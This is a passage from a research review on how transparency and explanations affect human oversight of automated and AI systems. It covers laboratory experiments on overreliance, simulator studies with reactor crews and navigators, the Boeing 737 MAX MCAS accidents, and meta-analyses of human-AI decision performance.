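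The reliability of the advice may matter more. Gegoff and colleagues gave some participants a Recommender that was right 65 per cent of the time and others one that was right 90 per cent of the time. With high transparency, people rejected 76 per cent of the wrong advice from the less reliable version and 65 per cent from the more reliable one. This fits the theory that people check less when a system is usually right, which would weaken oversight of a reliable adaptive system. But the evidence is weak, because the overall test for such an effect was not significant and each person with the more reliable version saw at most a dozen wrong proposals. Reliability also can't explain why transparency helped people catch errors in Mercado's experiment but not at 65, 75, 80 or 90 per cent reliability in the Western Australian experiments.

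A better explanation is that the extra information was correct in one experiment and wrong in the other. In Mercado's experiment, the information behind each recommendation was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, so people could rely on the display and notice that it didn't support the plan. In the Western Australian task, the chart contained the same mistake as the proposal, so the proposal looked sound to anyone who read only the chart. People had to go back to the map to discover that the rain was missing. The robot whose map shows a clear corridor where there are crates presents the same difficulty. An adaptive system that explains itself from its own sensor readings and predictions will often have this problem, so the less encouraging results are probably more relevant.

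This explanation is plausible but untested, because the two sets of experiments also differ in other ways, including what the display said. People who read that the effect of fog is uncertain know what to doubt, whereas a label such as "somewhat confident" applies to the whole proposal and doesn't show them where to look. That could be why stating a specific uncertainty improved discrimination in one experiment, while stating general confidence only shifted the bias in another.

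Adding information to an explanation can also remove its benefit. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which people guided a convoy with advice about its route. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations when they were given a short reason, such as dense fog in the area. This benefit disappeared when the display also stated how old the fog report was. People apparently found the report's age ambiguous, although it seems like something an overseer should know.

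People may also read the reasoning instead of checking it. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants could verify the advice with a calculator for a small financial penalty. With more transparency, they used the calculator less, and their decisions were no more accurate. Loft and colleagues count the reduction in checking as a benefit, which is fair if the display lets people reach equally good decisions with less effort. But when more money was at stake, people checked more and rejected more of the wrong advice. This effect of stakes did not recur in the first 2025 experiment on optional transparency, so it may not be dependable.

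### The reviews and an objection to the model

Reviews of the wider field are more positive. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) summarises three. It reports that Bhaskara and colleagues (2020) and van de Merwe and colleagues (2022) both concluded that transparency generally helps people and automation work together. The meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues (2023), which pooled results from many experiments, found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, improved situation awareness, and made people depend more on the automation.

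These conclusions are compatible with the Western Australian results, because relying more on advice that is usually right raises accuracy even if people catch no more errors. In the 2024 experiment, overall accuracy rose from about 82 to 86 per cent, almost entirely because people accepted correct advice more often (hits). A large average benefit is a good reason to build transparent displays for people who reject too much good advice, but a much weaker reason to expect the displays to prevent bad decisions.

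Bhaskara's earlier review, from 2017, covered only five studies but separated the kinds of information more carefully. Showing the software's reasoning generally improved performance. Adding predictions or uncertainty did not reliably improve it further, except in Mercado's experiment. The effects on trust were inconsistent.

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, object to the three-level model itself. They conclude that research has not shown either that designers can turn the model into displays consistently or that those displays have the effects the model predicts. Designers assign the same kind of content to different levels in different displays, even among displays from the laboratory that developed the model, and some displays show content from one level in several places. Performance does not always improve from one level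 to the next, the evidence on situation awareness is sparse and weak, and many of the experiments lack a proper baseline.

The experiments in Bhaskara's 2017 review support the complaint about consistency. The display one step above reasoning added information about uncertainty in Mercado's study, about predicted outcomes in another, and about the age of a report in Wright's. The Western Australian experiments also differ from one another. The 2024 experiment includes how the software calculated its scores in Level 2, while *Deciphering Automation Transparency* assigns it to Level 3.

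Each experiment still compares two or more actual displays, so the objection doesn't undermine any single experiment. But applying a result to a new system because its display has the same level is risky. A team that wanted a "Level 3" display for SWIM could add a forecast of response times, a warning that the traffic sensor is unreliable, or a chart of how the software arrived at its forecast. An operator would learn only from the warning that the readings behind the decision might be wrong.

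## Evidence from trained operators in simulators and in service

Most of the evidence on transparency comes from students and crowdworkers, even in research about dangerous equipment. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments set in safety-critical work. Twelve used people without expertise in the job, and only four used experts. Of those four, two used car drivers, one used airline pilots and one used licensed nuclear operators. Research on automation in general has the same gap. Jamieson and Skraaning note in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 studies in a major pooled analysis had any participants who weren't students.

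Trained operators know things that the display doesn't show. Someone who has started up a reactor many times may notice, even without an explanation, that a pressure reading makes no sense. An explanation might therefore help a trained operator less than a student, but it might also help more because the operator knows what to do with it.

### Three experiments with licensed reactor crews

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report three experiments with licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the running of a whole nuclear plant. Some conditions used conventional displays, and others showed more of what the automation was doing.

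The first two experiments dealt with devices that automate individual components. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, sort these devices by function. Controllers regulate values such as temperature and pressure. Interlocks block actions that would be unsafe at that moment. Limitations and protections keep values within set bounds, and programs switch groups of components on or off in a fixed order. Each device is simple, but an operator who can't see it may be baffled when, for example, an interlock keeps a valve from opening.

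The transparent displays showed this automatic activity next to the component it affected. They also added verbal messages and separate screens for following controllers and programs in detail. The third experiment tested a different kind of automation, which carried out the plant's operating procedures by itself. Crews with low transparency had to work out what it was doing from the plant's readings. Crews with high transparency had extra displays that listed the current step, any alerts, upcoming actions and completed actions.

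van de Merwe and colleagues give the fullest account of the results:

| Effect of transparency on | Experiments 1 and 2 (components) | Experiment 3 (whole plant) |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting deviations in the plant | Better | Worse |
| Checking system information | Better | Worse |
| Responding to upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Achieving the goals of the task | Better | No difference |
| Workload, as crews rated it | Lower | No difference |
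| Situation awareness | No difference in 1, better in 2 | No difference |

The abstract of the 2019 paper gives neither crew numbers nor effect sizes. The directions of the effects are useful, but a designer can't tell from them whether "faster" means by two seconds or two minutes.

The behavioural results deserve more weight than the situation awareness result, which seems to favour explanations, because a crew can't detect a deviation or complete a start-up just by feeling well informed. In the first experiment, the messages reported only what equipment had failed. In the second, some messages also gave the reason, and crews who received those reported better awareness. But they rated themselves on a questionnaire that, as van de Merwe and colleagues note, may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. The third experiment used a different measure, so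 the scores aren't directly comparable.

*Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Skjerve et al., 2002) describes two closely related simulator experiments at the OECD Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Licensed operators had to handle two types of automation malfunction, with either explicit information about the automation's activity or only indirect signs of it. The first experiment found no clear effect on how well operators and automation performed together, though it pointed to specific changes that the display needed. The second found a clear benefit from the explicit information.

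These are probably the first two experiments of the 2019 paper, since the simulator work, the participants and the comparison all match. If so, the benefit in the first experiment depends on the measure used. It would also mean that the crews faced automation that was really going wrong, a condition few studies of explanations have included.

### Why the whole-plant experiment may be the better guide

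A self-adaptive system has more in common with the automation in the third experiment. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, who describe the 2009 study, that automation took the plant from a cold start to 50 per cent of reactor power and did basic monitoring during the process. The operators supported it when something failed. SWIM's managing system also chooses and carries out actions for the whole website while a person watches. Its explanations, like those of XRL-DINE, would typically appear on a separate dashboard.

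The comparison has limits. A fixed rule that adds a server whenever load passes 80 per cent is much closer to one of the plant's controllers, so the first two experiments are a better guide to explaining it. The start-up automation followed written procedures, so a crew could in principle check each step against them. An operator watching a learned policy trade revenue against response time has no procedure to check it against, which probably makes the job harder.

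Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the extra displays failed to help because crews struggled to watch the plant and the automation at once, and the separate displays drew their attention. Skraaning and colleagues, in the 2020 report that criticised the three-level transparency model, cite the experiment as an example of how showing the automation's workings can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks.

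Distraction fits the results better than overload does, because the crews did not report a higher workload. People absorbed in a screen about the automation can miss an alarm without feeling busy.

The crews could also have lost track of the plant's state altogether, a known risk when automation handles most tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning looked for this in the performance data, the video and simulator logs and the debriefing interviews. They identified 17 probable episodes, had experts examine them, and concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. The crews' poorer detection of deviations therefore seems to have had a narrower cause.

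The experiment can't show what that cause was. The crews had never worked with automation that took control of a whole plant, and they might have learned to use the displays with practice. The researchers also varied staffing, overview displays and the difficulty of the scenarios. The type of automation, the crews' familiarity with it and the position of the information all differed from those in the first two experiments. A useful follow-up would keep the plant-wide automation and move the same information next to the components it concerns.

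Designers can take a simple precaution before that study is done. In SWIM, they could show the reason for removing two servers beside the graph of response times, so that an operator who reads the reason also sees the growing backlog.

### Ship navigators and a collision-avoidance system

Transparency also improved situation awareness among nautical navigators, but it took them longer. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret the output of an autonomous system that avoids collisions and groundings. The thesis that contains the experiment, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, describes how the team prepared by observing and interviewing 11 navigators to find out what information they need, then holding design workshops with five.

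The experiment used 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and four levels of transparency. The levels differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

More transparency improved navigators' situation awareness without increasing their workload. But when the display included the system's reasoning, they took longer to understand what the system had decided and what it planned to do. Complex traffic lowered awareness, increased workload and slowed comprehension whatever the display showed, except that with more transparency, navigators' understanding of the system's reasoning did not decline.

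With transparency, the students who chose between unmanned vehicles in the Western Australian experiments became faster and the navigators became slower, perhaps because their tasks differed. The students' display did part of the calculation for them. The navigators only had to understand the system, and the reasoning gave them more to read. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise care in applying transparency where time is short. That advice applies to SWIM, where an operator has about a minute to cancel a new server.

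The navigators' results are about comprehension. The experiment's abstract doesn't mention any wrong manoeuvre for them to catch or give rates of acceptance or rejection.

*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) applies contrastive explanations to ships that navigate themselves under human supervision. These explanations might help navigators catch some wrong manoeuvres. In a study by Sukkerd and colleagues, crowdworkers became much better at rejecting bad robot routes when they saw the alternatives. A navigator who reads why the system rejected a turn to port could at least compare that reason with the view from the bridge.

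### Pilots who check less, and pilots who reject by rule

In one experiment in van de Merwe and colleagues' review, airline pilots checked an automated planner's recommendations less when the planner was more transparent. The pilots acted as ground operators who had to find alternative landing sites for aircraft that couldn't reach their destinations. The planner recommended diversions, and the pilots were supposed to check whether each one was valid.

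Participants in Loft and colleagues' study also did less checking. This is dangerous if the display repeats the planner's mistake, for example by listing a closed runway as open.

In McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment, where confidence displays reduced automation bias, some pilots said they had rejected all low-confidence advice. That rule was sensible when most of this advice was wrong, and following it required no understanding of icing or the software. But if an update made 60 per cent of the low-confidence advice right, pilots who still rejected all of it would reject more good advice than bad.

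### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 provide evidence from service. Boeing had fitted the new model with larger engines, which had to sit further forward and higher on the wing. According to Skraaning and colleagues, this made pilots more likely to raise the nose too steeply during take-off and risk a stall. Boeing added software to compensate because it wanted the aircraft to handle like earlier 737s, partly because training pilots for a new type is expensive.

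The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which worked only when the pilots were flying manually. It used a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the reading indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS adjusted the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down.

On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, faulty sensors gave angle-of-attack readings that were far too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots tried to counter a system they could not see or understand. The crashes killed 346 people. Skraaning and colleagues misprint this figure as 364.

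The pilots were the backup for MCAS and had to correct the stabiliser by hand if it went wrong. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the training for pilots moving to the new model, and the flight crew's operations manual did not mention it. Nothing in the cockpit showed when MCAS was active or what it was doing. Boeing had considered a light to warn of an MCAS failure, but later combined it with the failure light for another system.

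Much of this was deliberate. Emails that came out in the US congressional inquiry contain requests to remove MCAS from the manual and the training material. Minutes of a Boeing meeting record a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

Skraaning and colleagues conclude that information about how the system worked could have helped the pilots tremendously. *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* (2022) calls the case a catastrophic failure of transparency. But the 2020 report also lists, from the Indonesian investigators' findings about Lion Air, problems that no explanation would have removed. MCAS did not require several sensors to agree before it acted, sensor maintenance was prone to failure, and the cockpit interface overloaded pilots and obscured problems.

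Skraaning and colleagues accept that some automation can stay hidden. Electronic stability control in cars corrects skids silently and saves thousands of lives a year, and drivers would gain little from having each correction explained. They even suggest that a hidden MCAS might have been safe with better sensors, maintenance and displays. Hiding automation seems acceptable only if it never needs a person to intervene, which Boeing wrongly assumed of MCAS.

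### Why accidents can't measure the benefit of an explanation

The 737 MAX accidents are strong evidence that missing information matters, because pilots can hardly diagnose a system they don't know exists. They are poor evidence about how much any particular explanation would have helped. Boeing could have provided at least four things:

- a page in the manual describing MCAS
- a light that came on whenever MCAS moved the stabiliser
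- a message giving the reason, such as "Nose down: angle of attack too high"
- a warning that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed.

All four count as greater transparency, but their effects would have been quite different. The third is closest to what designers of adaptive systems usually mean by an explanation, and it might have been the most harmful. It would have been based on the faulty sensor's data, giving the pilots a false but plausible reason to let the nose drop. The fourth would have pointed them towards the fault. The accidents provide no evidence for ranking the four, because the crews had none of them.

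Estimating how often an explanation prevents a crash would require comparing crews who faced the same fault with and without a given message. Accident inquiries can't provide that comparison because they start from flights that ended badly, and flights on which a crew coped with a fault get much less attention.

The order of events makes the case even harder to interpret. By some accounts, Boeing did not tell pilots about MCAS until after the Lion Air crash. The Ethiopian Airlines crash came more than four months later, so disclosure alone did not prevent a second accident. Knowing that a system exists doesn't ensure that pilots will recognise its effects within seconds in a noisy cockpit. The information may still have been useful, since other crews may have used it successfully.

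Researchers can count interventions directly in controlled experiments. In *How a Visual Alert Reduced Unnecessary Human Intervention in an Automated Vehicle*, Bogg and Birrell tested a display for people who supervise automated vehicles remotely. It showed the probability that a vehicle might need help and timed how long a stationary vehicle had been waiting. A visual alert appeared ten seconds after a vehicle stopped. The alert reduced unnecessary interventions, which matters when one person supervises many vehicles.

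This comes closer to measuring oversight than a trust score does, because it concerns what supervisors did. But the reduction is a clear gain only if they still step in when a vehicle really is stuck. Studies of people supervising cloud services or networks would face the same problem, and in live operation somebody would also have to establish afterwards which decisions were wrong.

### What overseers ask for

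People who have tried overseeing an AI system ask for explanations, but also for several other things. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops with 12 people with grading experience in computer science or psychology. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers. They then discussed what they had needed and designed a better interface on paper. Their answers are opinions, and the workshops did not compare how many errors people caught with different interfaces.

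Twenty minutes for 82 answers is about 15 seconds each. Most participants nevertheless began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's, which they found inefficient and frustrating. On reflection, they preferred to check a selection, such as answers with no points or full points, unusual answers, and cases where a mistake by the AI might cause a student to fail.

People in every group wanted to know more about the AI. They asked for its accuracy, its confidence in each mark, the steps behind a decision, and highlights showing which parts of an answer had decided the mark. One participant thought that not having this information had made it harder to oversee the AI and easier to slip back into grading.

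They also wanted a clearer idea of their own job, which an explanation of the AI's reasoning would not have given them. The participants disagreed about what they were responsible for, and the familiar layout of an exam led some to treat the task as ordinary grading. Two groups left out a button to accept or reject each answer because it would have encouraged people to go through the answers one by one. Another proposal was to separate finding errors from fixing them.

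Motivation came up repeatedly, and some participants felt bored or useless. One who had looked for undeserved points felt bad about taking them away from students, while another enjoyed saving students from failing unfairly. Feelings like these could bias oversight regardless of how well someone understands the system. A grader who dislikes lowering marks may see that a mark is too generous and leave it alone. An operator might similarly hesitate to cancel a change that colleagues had been waiting for.

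Some requests could make oversight worse. Several participants wanted to treat the AI as a colleague, and one group designed it as a penguin that danced when a student's answer was good. Faas and colleagues warn that a human-like AI may make overseers more biased. The penguin might make a dull task more bearable, but it would also dance when the AI wrongly marked an answer as good.

Another participant wanted to start with the marks in which the AI had the lowest confidence, "where they need me most". This is a reasonable use of limited time if low-confidence marks are usually wrong. But it leaves the AI's confident mistakes until last, and with 15 seconds per answer, a grader may never reach them.

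## Experiments on explanations and overreliance in AI-assisted decisions

Researchers have run far more experiments on people who take advice from an AI than on people who supervise adaptive systems. In the standard design, a participant sees a case, such as a loan application, along with an AI's recommendation, and makes the final decision. Some participants also see an explanation. The experimenters know the right answers and include some wrong recommendations, so they can count how often each group accepts the wrong ones.

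The results are hard to interpret when the AI is much more accurate than its users. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which people were right 51 per cent of the time on their own and 75 per cent with an AI that explained itself, while the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would have raised their score. For their own experiments, Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people.

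### Explanations that increased acceptance of wrong advice

In the experiments, 1,626 crowdworkers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the test questions. A comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short written argument for the recommended answer.

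On beer reviews, people were right 82 per cent of the time on their own, 89 per cent with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88 per cent with an explanation as well. The explanation did not raise overall accuracy because it made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations had the same two effects on test questions.

The exception was book reviews, where explaining the recommended answer improved accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 5 per cent. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and participants saw the right answer after every case, so they may have learned to distrust the AI. Bansal and colleagues overgeneralise when they say that explanations increased acceptance whether or not the AI was right.

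They also tried showing evidence for the runner-up answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't measurably improve, perhaps because someone who doubts a recommendation still has to find the right answer. Similarly, an operator who suspects that SWIM is wrong to add a server still has to decide how to handle the traffic.

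Better-written explanations didn't improve accuracy either, although people liked them. On beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw explanations prepared by a researcher rated the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated apartment prices with help from a simple model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but some also saw the whole formula behind each prediction, which added, for example, $350,000 for every bathroom.

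That rule works for ordinary apartments but fails for one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the formula could see what caused the error, yet they stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who saw only the prediction. A repeat with lower prices gave the same result. This apartment was invented and had no true price, but people who saw the formula also made larger errors on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

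People who saw a formula with only two features were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but this better understanding didn't make them better at correcting it. If the evaluation had included only comprehension questions, its results would have supported showing the formula.

A smaller experiment on loans used explanations closer to those an adaptive system might give. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 121 people to decide on 12 loan applications with an AI that was wrong on four. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw how much weight the model gave to each feature, such as income. A third saw the model's prediction of how much money the lender would gain or lose under each option. For SWIM, the equivalent would be a forecast of revenue with and without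 a new server.

People accepted 62.0 per cent of the wrong recommendations without an explanation, 62.5 per cent with feature weights and 70.9 per cent with predicted outcomes. The increase could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). Overall accuracy barely differed, because people who saw predicted outcomes also accepted slightly more of the right recommendations (about 84 per cent, against 80 per cent without an explanation). The signal detection formulas give a d′ of about 0.53 without explanations and 0.43 with predicted outcomes, while c moves from −0.57 to −0.77. If the difference is real, predicted outcomes mostly made people more inclined to accept recommendations, whether right or wrong.

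The extra acceptance came mainly from recommendations to refuse a loan, where the screen showed a predicted loss. Jakubik and colleagues had expected this, because people tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains. An adaptive system that predicts that pages will load slowly unless it adds a server might persuade operators for the same reason.

This result seems to conflict with *Assessing Policy Updates*, in which people were better at judging a retrained agent after seeing its old and new behaviour side by side. But those participants saw what the agents actually did, whereas the loan applicants' predicted outcomes came from the same model as the recommendation, so an error in the model would affect both. A forecast that SWIM computes from its own model of traffic would have the same weakness.

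### Why an explanation might discourage checking

One proposed reason is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suggest in *To Trust or to Think* that people seldom work through each explanation and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is. The best evidence for this is an experiment by Lai and Tan, which Jakubik and colleagues cite, where participants followed the AI more often when it came with explanations, even when the content of the explanations was random.

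Other results suggest that this doesn't always happen. In the first apartment experiment, participants who saw the two-feature formula reported slightly more confidence in the model than those who saw an eight-feature model whose workings were hidden, but they did not follow its ordinary predictions any more closely. In the repeat with lower prices, even the difference in confidence was not significant. In a later experiment on mazes, people accepted wrong advice about as often with a hard-to-read explanation as with none. If every explanation made an AI look competent, the hard-to-read one should have increased acceptance.

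Information overload is another possible explanation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted participants from the apartment itself. In their fourth experiment, they warned half of the 800 participants about apartments with an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, unwarned participants who saw the formula corrected the model less than those who didn't. With the warning, the difference disappeared for one of the two unusual apartments and was no longer statistically significant for the other.

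That fits the overload explanation but doesn't prove it, since nobody measured where participants were looking. The warning also prompted participants to take the unusual layout into account, which would help regardless of what caused the original mistake. For a designer, the reason the warning works may not matter much. A message that current traffic is unlike anything the system has handled before could be more useful than a full account of how the system chose among its options.

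People may also decide that checking isn't worth the trouble. Bansal and colleagues classified a sample of participants' descriptions of how they had worked. In this sample, 138 mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning. Some had used the highlighted words to read faster, so the AI's highlighting determined which words they read.

### Making checking cheaper than doing the task

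*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that overreliance is often a strategic choice. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer, or accept it unchecked. Accepting it takes the least effort but risks a mistake. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier, and do little when checking remains about as hard as the task.

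Their account is verbal, but a simple inequality captures the main idea. Checking is worthwhile when

p × q × L > C

Here p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, q is the chance that a check finds and fixes the error, L is the loss from an error that gets through, and C is the effort of checking. A good explanation lowers C or raises q. An explanation that only makes the AI look competent lowers the person's estimate of p, so checking seems less worthwhile. The same explanation could have both effects, which may be one reason the experiments disagree.

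Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people. In most of the studies, people had to find the true exit of a maze from four candidates, with help from an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the recommended exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The highlighted path did not measurably change overreliance in small or medium mazes, which people could solve without much help. It reduced overreliance in the largest maze, a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Checking a path for walls is much easier than searching a maze of that size.

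The researchers then made the explanation harder to use by replacing the path with written directions such as "left, up, right". People accepted more wrong answers than with the highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation. An easier version, which turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, eliminated overreliance, although only 15 people saw it.

Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when the stakes were higher (50 cents for a correct maze instead of one cent). In the last study, participants could earn 100 credits working with only a recommendation, or fewer credits working with an explanation as well. They gave up about 17 more credits for the explanation on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for highlighted paths than for written directions. People seem to value explanations more when the explanations save them more effort.

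The maze studies are good evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance, and they suggest why explanations failed elsewhere. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that the reviews in Bansal's study were too easy for an explanation to save much effort, and that the arguments about test questions took too much effort to follow. This is plausible, but researchers could explain almost any disappointing result this way if they judged the difficulty of the task only afterwards. The maze studies are more convincing because the researchers varied the difficulty deliberately.

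The walls shown in the mazes were always correct, so participants could also see that a wrong path conflicted with them. Operators may not have this advantage, because a faulty sensor distorts both the reason SWIM gives and the readings they would check it against.

### Explanations that let people verify an answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps someone decide on a particular case only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. If an AI answers "Ulm" to a question about Einstein's birthplace and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer at once. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader learns why it gave that answer but not whether the rest of the review is scathing.

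Fok and Weld support this with a table of 29 published comparisons. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five, and in all five the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the recommendation and its confidence score, without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were public, and whether an explanation "enables verification" is partly a matter of judgement.

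Their theory also implies that an explanation need not describe the AI's actual reasoning, and could even be invented afterwards, provided that the person can use it to check the answer. This may be true of a single decision, but operators also need to repair recurring faults. An operator who adjusts SWIM's weights because of an invented reason could make its later decisions worse.

An example from Fok and Weld shows why adaptation decisions are difficult to verify. Suppose a maze has three exits and the AI must find the one with the shortest path. A highlighted path to the recommended exit proves that the exit is reachable but not that the others are further away. They predict that this explanation wouldn't help, but that showing the shortest paths to all three exits would.

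Most adaptation decisions are of this second kind. An operator can usually see that adding a server is possible, but must judge whether it is better than lowering the dimmer or waiting. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan's experiment fits the prediction, because people rejected many more bad robot routes when they saw the alternatives and their costs. However, a maze stays the same while someone studies it, whereas the best number of servers depends on traffic that hasn't arrived yet, so even a complete comparison leaves some doubt.

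### Making people commit to an answer first

A designer can change when people see an explanation rather than the explanation itself. Buçinca and colleagues compared three "cognitive forcing functions", which are ways to interrupt quick acceptance of the AI's recommendation. One group had to answer before seeing the recommendation and could then revise their answer. Another had to wait 30 seconds for the recommendation, and a third saw it only on request.

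The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient that had the most carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. The simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove 75 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so people could catch the mistake by comparing the list with the picture.

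| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Explanation with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong recommendation accepted | – | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

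Forcing functions reduced overreliance, but people still did far worse on the AI's mistakes than people who had no AI. Total accuracy hardly changed, because people caught more of the AI's errors but also rejected more of its good advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply that when it was right, people chose the right ingredient about 67 per cent of the time with forcing functions and about 72 per cent without them.

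The experiment doesn't show how much of the overreliance the explanations caused, because every recommendation came with one. It also doesn't show that committing first is the best method, because the three forcing functions did not differ significantly.

The apartment experiments provide some further support for having people commit to their own answer first. When 1,000 people priced every apartment before they saw the model, seeing its formula no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. But this compares separate experiments whose procedures also differed in other ways. For example, these participants could see their own earlier estimate when they gave a final price, while those in the first two experiments saw their guess of the model's prediction.

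Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off between catching errors and pleasing users. Participants rated the systems with forcing functions as significantly more complex. They also trusted and liked these systems a little less, but those differences could be due to chance. There was clearer evidence that people who gave higher trust and preference ratings did worse when the AI was wrong. A team that chose its display from user ratings could easily pick the one that let more errors through.

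The benefit may also depend on how much a person enjoys demanding thinking, which participants reported in a short questionnaire. When the AI was wrong, both those who enjoy it and those who don't became better at identifying the ingredient to remove. But only those who enjoy it improved significantly on the whole task, which included finding the best replacement, and their success rate was still only 11 per cent, up from 2 per cent.

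### What the meta-analyses add

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two performed better alone. Explanations made no significant difference to either result.

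Explanations can still affect decisions when overall performance doesn't change. In Bansal's beer reviews, they improved performance when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out, so a meta-analysis of overall performance would record no effect. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to pay less attention to explanations, which is reasonable advice for raising average accuracy. But assessing oversight also requires measuring performance on wrong recommendations, which their meta-analysis doesn't report.

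The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, people identified birds with 81 per cent accuracy alone and 90 per cent with help from an AI that was 73 per cent accurate. People detected fake hotel reviews with only 55 per cent accuracy alone and 69 per cent with help from an AI that was also 73 per cent accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

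*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, covers generative AI, which can write its own explanations. AI agents found the studies and extracted the results, giving 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

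This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but greater acceptance of the AI's advice could alone produce that association. In the experiments that also tested the AI by itself, the gains were largest where it outperformed people, and people in those experiments would have done better simply by agreeing with it more often. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that the analysis is exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways.

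In a planning experiment by Fouilhé and colleagues, also from 2026, people were more satisfied with a language model's answers than with templated ones, but their plans were not measurably better. This is a reason for caution about fluent explanations. Neither that experiment nor the meta-analysis measured how often people accepted wrong advice.

Raees and Papangelis selected only experiments that measured appropriate reliance. They found that interventions such as explanations improved it in seven experiments, worsened it in five, and had no clear effect in six.

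### Do the results apply to a running system?

Participants in these experiments judge one case at a time, and the next case appears only after they answer. An operator faces a continuous stream of decisions and first has to notice which ones deserve attention. Even an easy check becomes a burden if repeated every minute of a shift, so overreliance seems more likely among operators than among participants. An explanation with every decision also gives operators more to read.

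A stream of decisions also has the advantage that the operator can sometimes see what happened after each one. If pages slow down just after SWIM removes two servers, the operator has a reason to distrust the next removal. People who judged book reviews may have become more careful after seeing clear mistakes. But they learned the right answer every time, while an operator often can't tell whether the removal or a surge in traffic slowed the pages. Feedback will probably reduce overreliance only where the effects of a decision appear quickly and are easy to trace back to it.

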